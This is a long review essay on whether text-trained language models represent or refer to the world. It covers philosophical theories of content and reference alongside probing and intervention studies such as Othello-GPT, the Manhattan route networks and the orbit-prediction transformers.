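To represent something, a state must carry information about it, which means the state varies with that thing because of a causal connection, as the activity of edge cells in the visual cortex varies with edges. The rest of the system must also use the state because of that information. Without this second requirement, every effect would represent its cause, and a puddle would represent the rain that formed it.

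Information and use still don't explain how a state can be wrong. The edge cells sometimes fire when no edge is there, as when people look at Kanizsa's triangle, a figure that makes them see the outline of a triangle nobody has drawn. This is a mistake only if the cells are supposed to indicate edges, rather than whatever sets them off. The usual explanation of what they are supposed to indicate appeals to history. Hearts pump blood and make a sound, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Similarly, the cells' function is to indicate edges, because evolution kept them for doing so. Learning can also give a state a function, within a single lifetime.

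This makes content depend on the past, which some people find hard to accept. Suppose the random numbers in an untrained network happened to equal the weights of a trained model. The two would give the same answers to every question. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained network's states would represent nothing, because no training had selected them for anything.

A text-only model meets the information condition fairly easily, because it takes little for text to carry some information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to most people who think about enriched uranium, who got all their information about it from others. They add that the form of language sometimes mirrors events, as when people tell a story in the order things happened. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language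 Models?*, is more doubtful, because people write so much about absent, past and invented things that the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a nearby coconut. This is a serious problem for a state that is supposed to indicate rain here and now, but less serious for a state about how rain is related to clouds, because a great many texts contain information about that relation regardless of where they were written.

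Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and checking whether the model's answers change. The condition on the state's history is the difficult one, because pretraining only compares one token with another.

### Two routes through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on post-training. Suppose that raters always prefer the one of two answers with fewer falsehoods. If an internal state helps the model give true answers about rain because it carries information about rain, this training will tend to preserve it. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents when it leads to a false answer. It can have this function even if the model is not accurate overall, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping.

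One critic, Grindrod, finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether there is meaning, when pretraining gives models most of their impressive abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performing impressively is different from having states that represent things, since simple animals have such states and a complicated system could perform well without them.

Schüle (2024) raises a more difficult objection in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, that post-training controls a model's output without greatly altering its internal representations. If a state existed before post-training and did not change, it is unclear how post-training could have given it a function. The best answer is probably that selection can maintain a trait as well as create one. If the state had led to false answers, post-training would have weakened it. But this answer applies only to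 states that the training examples tested, so Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where raters rewarded accuracy.

Raters also can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them share a popular mistake, training rewards the mistake, and one could argue that the model's states have the function of matching the raters' opinions. The argument that these states are about the world is more convincing if the raters look things up, or if a program checks the answer by running the model's code. So whether a state is about the world may depend on how carefully a company checks its training data.

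Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to the idea that post-training could determine whether a model's states refer. In his thought experiment, a pretrained model is already so good that post-training leaves every weight unchanged. The result is two identical files, but on the view he rejects, only the one that went through post-training has states that refer. If people kept copying both files, the internet would fill with identical models, some of which understood language and some of which didn't, and Søgaard considers this absurd.

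Coelho Mollo and Millière accept results of this kind, and physically identical things can certainly differ because of their histories, as a banknote differs from a perfect forgery. But a banknote's history does not explain how the paper folds or burns. Anyone who wants a model's representations to explain what it does will also want an account of how the model works now, which the conditions on information and use provide.

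The other route needs only pretraining, and Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about it. Because there are far more ways to describe a storm than there are storms, a model that tracked the storm could predict many different texts without memorising each one. Training favours this wherever it is more economical than memorising. Their best evidence is a small network trained on the moves of a board game, which developed states that match the board and influence its next prediction. They expect this only in limited domains, because most writing lacks a game's fixed pieces and exact rules. A weather log falls somewhere in between, since its pressures and wind directions follow physical regularities but the keeper's habits affect every line.

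None of these conditions involves eyes or limbs, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that referential grounding requires neither cameras nor bodies. They also argue that neither is sufficient. A network called CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and they doubt that this gives its internal states the function of tracking anything beyond the match. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for the robot to carry out. The model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so attaching it to the robot adds nothing to what its states are about.

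Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about SayCan is convincing, but their doubt about CLIP seems inconsistent with their view of pretraining. Keeping track of dogs would be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with captions about dogs, much as keeping track of a board is an efficient way to predict moves. Even so, CLIP's states would get their function from the training, not from the mere presence of a camera. Newer robot models do learn from whether their actions succeed. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such training selects states because they help the model change the world. They also suggest that a model's states may track features that correspond to no human concept. If so, a state could be about some feature of the weather that people have no concept for, rather than about rain.

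### When a match becomes a map

Williams starts from a different family of theories, on which representations mirror what they represent. A chart represents a coast because its marks are arranged like the places on the coast. A rat's brain contains cells that each fire in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the connections mirror the rat's surroundings. A structural correspondence pairs inner items with outer ones so that relations among the inner items preserve relations among the outer ones. The inner and outer relations can be of different kinds. For example, closeness between vectors could correspond to similarity between colours.

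Such matches are easy to produce. Suppose three lighthouses stand along a coast and the keeper owns three teacups with different prices. If we pair the cups with the lighthouses from north to south, cheapest cup first, the order of prices matches the order along the coast, but nobody would call the cups a map. Søgaard replies that matches in language models are less trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed and nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards.

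That reply helps with coincidences, but Williams also worries about matches that arise as by-products. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar sentences, so a model whose vectors mirrored only how colour words are used would also mirror the colours. To represent colours, the model has to exploit its match with them, and Williams divides this exploitation into causal sensitivity and relevance to success.

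Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the inner relation. Slight differences in shade between nerve cells might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Language models seem to respond to some relations between vectors. In one experiment, adding the same vector often changed a model's answer from a country to its capital.

Relevance to success means the system does better at its task because of the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between those patterns, the match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

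To apply this to a language model, we need to know what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is an error if the model's task is to name capitals correctly, but not if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

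Williams decides between the tasks by asking what made the behaviour persist. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually food, so a frog that swallows something inedible has failed. Pretraining does not correct a continuation that is false but likely, whereas raters in post-training can select against an answer because it is false. The same false but likely answer, "Warsaw", is therefore a success for a base model and an error for a model that raters have trained to be truthful.

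A base model might still have a map of the world. To predict what someone with a poor grasp of geography would write, it might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer. Or it might just store which city names go with which country names. Both methods could produce likely text, and Williams proposes an experiment to tell them apart.

The experiment needs countries whose capital is not the city people mention most. Australia may well occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers would find a layer of the network where the vectors for countries and cities roughly match both the real capitals and the word pairings. They would then adjust the vectors to fit the real capitals more closely and, in a separate test, to fit the word pairings more closely. If the first change improved the model's performance more than the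 second, the model was probably relying on a map of the world. Performance has to mean predicting likely text for a base model and giving true answers for a post-trained one. Williams notes that an existing experiment on cities' coordinates altered only how well the vectors matched the world, and judged base models by whether their answers were true.

The full experiment could distinguish a map of the world from a record of which names occur together, but not from the complete statistics of text. Those statistics include sentences such as "the capital of Australia is Canberra", and the pattern in those sentences matches the real capitals almost perfectly. The world and the complete statistics differ only where text is mistaken or out of date, as in the Kraków case. There the model would follow the text whether it had the function of tracking the world or the statistics, because it has no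 other source.

### Words with a history

The theories so far begin with states inside a system, but others begin with words. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) contrast two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants crawling through sand might happen to trace it, or a logic student named Luke might text it after reading one short, mistaken article. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

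Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But his message is still a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. According to externalism, this is because a chain of use connects Luke's word to Peano through the article and earlier speakers. In Hilary Putnam's example, many people cannot tell elms from beeches, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who can. If that is right, a word can refer to something without the speaker being able to recognise it, and the supposed need for that ability was the best reason for Harnad's insistence on the senses.

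Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the complaint that language models receive only the forms of words. Those forms come from people who were already using them to refer to things, whether or not the model can find that out. The deciding question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't, and they leave this open. Belonging might require intending to use words as others do. They suggest that this intention could be implicit, as it must be in small children who have never thought about reference.

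*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) puts more weight on this requirement. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to defer to the people it came from, so a word's history is not enough by itself. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) disputes an earlier step, arguing that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. Søgaard objects that history alone would be too permissive a standard. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their words have the same history, but only the first model seems to have learned anything about slamming. Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that they are discussing reference, not understanding, and that Luke can refer to Peano while understanding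 very little about him.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also look outside the model to explain what its outputs mean, but they think standard externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. In one of their examples, a network labels cases "high risk" or "low risk", and the labels people gave its training cases help determine what its outputs mean. They think the way readers would understand an output can also contribute to its meaning.

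Internalists look for meaning inside the speaker's mind instead. Baggio and Murphy (2024) give an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. According to Søgaard, they accept that causal chains explain reference for some kinds of words, but not in general, and they conclude that language models have only the relations between words. It does seem easier to trace "Peano" back to Peano than to find anything that "although" or "bad luck" could be traced back to. This limits what externalism can explain, but it does not show that the model's "Peano" fails to refer.

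### Libraries, photocopiers and Marion Starlight

A photocopy of the keeper's log refers to the rain as much as the original does, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this point in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to develop the idea that language models are cultural technologies like libraries. On this view, a model's words can refer, but only derivatively, because they inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text.

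The obvious difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swaps in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, though nobody wrote it. Its name and structure come from different sources, and the program reliably preserves both. A program that picks single words at random might also produce a sensible sentence, but only by luck, so its words would refer but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Language models resemble the first program, since they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

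Invented names are harder for this view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably no author had ever used it for him, so the model cannot have copied the reference.

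Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from other people involved. They doubt that it comes from raters, because they expect base models could do much the same. They also doubt that it depends on what the developers wanted the model for, or on the user, since a randomly generated prompt could contain the same request. They find Cappelen and Dever's appeal to readers more promising, but readers could also make sense of words the wind had blown into the sand.

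They conclude that the case is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A more modest conclusion is that something inside the model links the new name to Robespierre and guides what it writes next. A single example from GPT-4 does not establish even that, as Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge. But the example does show why we have to distinguish what words refer to from what internal states represent. The copier produces words about rain although nothing inside it represents rain, so we could have a correct theory of how a model's words refer and learn nothing from it about the model's internal states.

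### Who has to observe

Søgaard sorts the debate by four yes-or-no questions. Do models grasp relations between words? Do their words refer because of internal structure? Do they refer because of outside causes, such as the history of the training text? Or do outside causes give reference only to chatbots that learn from human feedback? Of the sixteen possible combinations of answers, twelve are consistent, and Søgaard finds defenders for only five. Bender and Koller answer no to every question, and Baggio and Murphy accept only that models grasp relations between words. The other three groups also accept that the words refer, one because of internal structure, one because of outside causes, and one because of outside causes but only for chatbots. Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the chatbot group, which leaves out their argument from pretraining.

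Søgaard defends a sixth combination, in which internal structure and outside causes both give reference to base models and chatbots. Colour words would get their reference mainly from structure, and names mainly from history. Part of the evidence is that software can often pair up the words of two languages without a dictionary, because their vectors are similar, and that something similar works between text and images. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference because it connects words with a representation of the world. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, it only connects one representation with another. Combining the two sources is still attractive, because history can determine which person "Peano" names while structure explains what a model can do with the name.

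Mandelkern and Linzen use an example to show which of these theories require observation. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes in thought. He learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" The question is whether his word "rain" is about rain.

Harnad's theory implies that it is not, unless Izzy could build up its meaning from the few things he has sensed. Harnad requires sensory contact for a basic vocabulary, though not for every word. Bender and Koller's argument also seems to require some access to what speakers are talking about, beyond their words. The other theories do not require observation. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, it could be enough that other people's corrections shaped Izzy's internal states. For Williams, it could be enough that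 he succeeds by exploiting a match with the world. For Mandelkern and Linzen, joining the community is enough. Internalists need not require observation either, if meaning depends on what is in Izzy's mind.

Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy refers to things outside the chamber. A sceptic could reply that Izzy refers because he is human and presumably means what he writes, whereas a language model may not. That is a fair reply, but a sceptic who makes it can no longer claim that the model's lack of senses prevents it from referring.

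Even the theories that do not require the model to observe usually require someone else to. The name "Peano" started with people who knew Peano, and raters need some source for the facts they check. Referring to rain in general requires much less than carrying information about a particular shower. If the keeper had filled in the log for 4 March without looking outside, the word "rain" in the log, the clerk's copy and the model's answer could still refer to rain, but none of them would carry any information from the keeper about the weather at noon that day.

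## What has been found inside the models

Researchers read a network's internal activity to test whether it carries information about something, and change that activity to test whether the network uses the information. They have found representations of game boards, maps and dates inside networks trained only on text or lists of symbols. They have also found networks that predict extremely well but don't seem to represent the structure that produced the data.

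### Reading the activity and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a language model's activity contains the latitudes of towns. The researcher enters thousands of town names and records the vector h at one layer for each. A fitting program then looks for the weights w and the constant b that bring

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

as close as possible to the true latitudes. The fitted formula is called a probe, and the researcher tries it on towns left out of the fitting. The usual score, R², is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than giving the average latitude every time.

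Researchers keep the probe simple because a complicated one might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a simple probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) read the positions of street intersections from a network trained on routes through Manhattan, with an R² of 0.988. The same method still reached about 0.53 on a network with random weights, presumably because the routes contain clues to position and even a random network preserves some of them.

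A good score also does not show whether the network uses the information. The latitudes could be encoded in a part of a layer's activity that has no effect on later layers.

To test whether the network uses the latitude that the probe reads from h, the researcher changes h so that the probe gives a latitude farther north, lets the network finish its calculation, and checks whether its answers about the town change to match. Any large enough change to h will affect the output somehow, so careful researchers also make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison. A failed intervention proves less than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information at several layers and the researcher may have changed only one.

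### What would count as a world model

"World model" is a loose term, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. It starts with a world W and an "observation function" α that turns the world into the network's input X. For a text-only model asked about the weather, α would include the keeper's look out of the window, the log and the clerk's copy. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into internal activity Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into an output Y. The network contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activity to M, such that

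$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The equation means that two routes from the world to M give the same result. For latitudes, one route is to look the town up on a map. The other goes through what people wrote, then the network's early layers, and then a probe, which serves as g.

Because this condition is easy to meet, three further tests apply. The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M off the input. It is *emergent* if no such function could read M off the output. This test excludes cases such as a network trained to print latitudes, which would have to contain them. The world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on M in a predictable way. For example, in a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers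 fixed that unit at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1.

The definition requires the network only to represent how things stand, not to work out what an action would lead to. Good performance is not enough to meet it. A program could play perfect noughts and crosses from a table of positions, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program models the game. The word "simple" is the definition's weak point. For the real world, they count a function as simple if a person can understand it, which they admit is vague. A network could also organise its activity around something real that nobody has thought to probe for.

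### Othello-GPT

The best-known world model of this kind is in a network trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, in which each token names one of the 60 squares where a disc can go. The lists do not show the board, and reconstructing it requires keeping track of discs that change colour when the opponent traps them. A probe could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When the researchers altered that activity so that the probe gave a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

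Later studies have complicated this result without overturning it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy depends on whether it classifies the discs by color or by whose turn it is. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong categories. Other studies found that the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so its representation of the board explains only part of its play. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original experiment, accept this.

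*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. One test checked whether each version allowed the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The championship version failed for most pairs of openings, while the other did well. When the researchers replaced some of the moves with unexpected ones, the championship version failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost perfectly. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests, including the probe. Championship players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so a network would plausibly learn less about the rules from their games.

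Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether training on Othello makes a network better at learning other things about the board. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a small sample, and checked whether different move lists leading to the same board received the same label. On this measure, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Some networks of another type, after further training to print the whole board, got squares wrong but often printed a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. These networks seem to have tracked little more than they needed to choose a legal move. The findings are compatible with the original intervention, which tested what a network uses to predict moves rather than what it can easily learn next.

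### Places, dates and capitals

Othello has exact rules and a small board, and the lists contain only legal moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something similar in the Llama-2 family, using three sets of places (worldwide, in the United States and in New York City) and three sets of dated items (historical figures, artworks and news headlines). Linear probes could recover both locations and dates. The results held up when the researchers reworded the prompts, and the models represented cities and landmarks in the same way. Some units, which they call "space neurons" and "time neurons", reliably tracked position or date.

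Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that this is enough to show a *learned* world model. Statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map, presumably because people tend to mention neighbouring towns together. If those statistics count as the network's input, the map existed before the network did any processing. They are right to warn against crediting the network with a clever calculation. But the prompt that names a town does not contain the statistics, so the network must have stored something about them in its weights. Their objection matters less to whether the text conveyed information about geography, since on either reading it did.

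The probes also didn't show whether the models use these maps. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *More than Correlation* with two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They moved the models' internal representations of cities closer to an arrangement that matches the true coordinates, or further from it. This affected how well the models predicted words and performed a task that needs geographical information, so the models were using the spatial information. But the experiment didn't include the comparison with word pairings that Williams later proposed.

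Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how models produce an answer. They gave models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters an example, such as France and Paris, followed by a new country. A key step in producing the answer was often adding a single vector. The vector that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu" when they added it in other contexts.

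The method was unreliable. According to Williams, the added vector had no effect in 37% of the capital-city cases, and it often moved the right city up the model's ranking without making it the answer. It failed less often at turning verbs into the past tense, and the same kind of addition also put words into capital letters. Tense and capitalization are properties of words, so the mechanism alone cannot show whether a model treats "Warsaw" as the seat of Poland's government or just as the word that goes with "Poland".

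### Likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical

Fiction and exaggeration make up a good deal of any large corpus, so it would help a model to distinguish what could happen from what could not. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined four categories of event: commonplace (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday). The categories differ in more than likelihood. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people gave impossible and nonsensical events almost the same likelihood, close to zero, but could still tell the two apart.

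Lepori and colleagues used a form of probing. They took pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and one about baking it inside a sigh (nonsensical). They recorded the model's activity at each full stop as a vector, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. For pairs like this one, the average is a direction that should separate impossible events from nonsensical ones. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activity lay further along that direction.

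Further tests used sentences from other experiments that broke the rules in different ways. One set included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings, whereas the original sentences violated physics. Another included sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher", which uses the same words as an ordinary sentence. A third was designed to mislead anything that relies on word association. For example, a microscope is more closely associated with scientific research than a traveller is, but only the traveller could pay for the research. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability as a guide to category in every comparison. Probability was systematically wrong on the research-funding type of sentence. Results for smaller models were mixed.

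The directions also predicted where people disagree. A simple statistical model used a sentence's position along three of them to estimate what share of people would call the event possible. It estimated 67% for staying awake for five days, and 53% of people said that was possible. For cleaning a cloud, it estimated 9% and the actual share was 5%, while an estimate based on sentence probability was 57%. The model did less well on staying awake for five years, estimating 25% when the actual share was 5%, but the estimate based on sentence probability was further off, at 60%.

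The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activity of two models as they completed sentences. One model normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". After a push towards the impossible, its continuations included "new song" and "snake". Other continuations were incoherent, such as treating a wound using a "3". On average, the continuations became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to nonsensical. But the comparison was with the undisturbed model, and a random push might also produce strange sentences. Lepori and colleagues describe this part of the work as preliminary.

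These findings suggest that text-trained models can separate the real world's constraints from how often people write about something, which should help with reporting bias. This ability wouldn't let a model determine whether it rained on 4 March.

### A map of Manhattan

In the main experiment of their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next turn in routes between Manhattan intersections. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from slightly varied versions of them and some from random walks. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

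The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every top prediction was a legal turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

Checking whether a model's next moves are legal can be a poor test of what it has learned about the board. In one invented game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. Their compression score measures how well a network treats such routes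 as equivalent, and the best network scored only 0.50 out of 1.

They also drew the map implied by the routes that this network generated. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors could not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the truth. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

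Some of the failures may have come from poor planning rather than a poor map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the test with a deep, narrow network and with journeys that required planning no further ahead than the training routes did. Beckmann and colleagues then examined the original network trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map inside it.

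Researchers averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection, which gave a characteristic direction in that activity for each one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these directions to identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used the directions, they put the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its true intersection and added the direction for another that called for a different final turn. The network chose the turn that was right for the false position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used the direction of a random intersection.

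The network also represented streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the network a move, the internal direction for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of cases. The network also represented which way the destination lay. When the researchers removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but could rarely reach a distant goal.

The generated map looked so bad because the network sometimes represented the wrong position, even though its internal map was good. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, where their directions overlap. When a long ride is still far from its goal, which hardly ever happens in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection but not at the true one. Boosting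 the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score is still well below 1, so the boost does not fix everything.

The compression score is ambiguous. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. The network had placed both routes in every pair at the same, correct intersection, but 94 of the pairs still failed the test. The failures arose later, as the rides became longer and harder.

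This defence covers only the network trained on random wanderings. The table puts the two studies' results side by side.

| Training routes | Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes when detours replace 10% of turns (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections reliably identified (Beckmann and colleagues) | Streets recovered by a probe (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
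| Slightly varied | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

(The detours are the legal turns that the network considered least likely.)

The original verdict looks right for the first two networks. They handled familiar journeys without much of a map, which would explain why they failed on detours. The earlier probe still identified the current intersection about nine times out of ten in these networks, perhaps because it averaged over rides and most rides use the same busy streets.

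The differences between the rows raise a concern about text-only models. People choose what seems worth writing, much as taxi drivers choose their routes. A corpus may therefore resemble the shortest routes more than the random ones, though it is vastly more varied than either. A street grid is also much easier to model than the weather, since it has a finite number of positions and each turn has exactly one result.

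### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper turns to planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

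They then trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. If it had calculated positions from forces, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. They used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas did not include distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

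That comparison favored the other system. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could learn very little about the mass from a list of positions, although the force on the planet is proportional to it. This can't fully explain the transformer's failure, however, because the positions do show how strongly a planet's path bends at each distance from the sun.

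*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains more of what went wrong. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances this badly is unlikely to find a law about distance.

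Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received. Newton's law needs only the last two. For a short time step Δt and a sun of mass M, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}$$

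The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. The alternative, Kepler's method, is to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it.

In networks given two past positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). In networks given a hundred, it could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The networks given a hundred positions also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. This probe evidence would be stronger if altering the network's representation of the ellipse changed the predicted orbit to match.

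If the result holds, it explains how a network can predict very well without learning the mechanism, much as someone with a century of tide readings could predict next month's tides without considering the moon. Training rewards a network for predicting the record. Forces and ellipses predict the same orbits, so the record doesn't favour forces, and when the record is long and the network can make mistakes, the network may favour the ellipse. More orbits of the same kind would not change this, because the two methods give different predictions only in situations that the record leaves out, such as a second star passing close to the planet.

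The network with the ellipse still has a world model. The size and shape of an orbit are facts about the orbit, and a simplified picture of the world is a model of it by the definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. This model can be used to answer fewer questions than Newton's. Liu and colleagues reasonably reserve true scientific understanding for the mechanism, but a representation can be about planets without meeting that standard.

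A language model also differs from a network trained only on orbits because its training text includes physics books that state Newton's law, so it does not have to discover the law from lists of positions. It may still fail to apply the law where it should.

### General-purpose language models

Researchers have mostly found detailed maps like the taxi network's in small networks trained on a single subject. Much of the evidence about general-purpose models comes from their behaviour. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not the other, and its compression score was 0.21.

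Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models predict the next description in text-only simulations, such as a household where a character opens drawers and moves objects. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5 gave the exact description 67% of the time in the household, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 77% of the time. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 99.9% after training on 40,000 recorded sessions, though only 79% on a simulated shopping site. So language models can learn to track such a simulation very closely from text, but these scores do not show how they do it.

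In December 2026, Barenholtz argued in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* that a language model contains no model of the world and just writes one word at a time, feeding each word back in to produce the next. The taxi network also produces one turn at a time and feeds each turn back in, yet researchers can change its position on an internal map and predict which way it will turn.

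## Colour, smell and touch learned from words

A long enough list of turns can convey a whole street grid, because the grid consists entirely of relations between places. Colours seem to involve more than relations. A writer can explain that red is closer to orange than to green, give its wavelength and mention tomatoes, and still leave out how red looks. Sensory concepts are the hardest test for a text-only model because text leaves out what observation would supply.

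John Locke expected blind people to fail the same test. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny retell his example of a blind person who learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks the word refers to their texture.

### What people born blind know

In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it, as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues recount in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). Blind adults also know that orange is like red and unlike blue.

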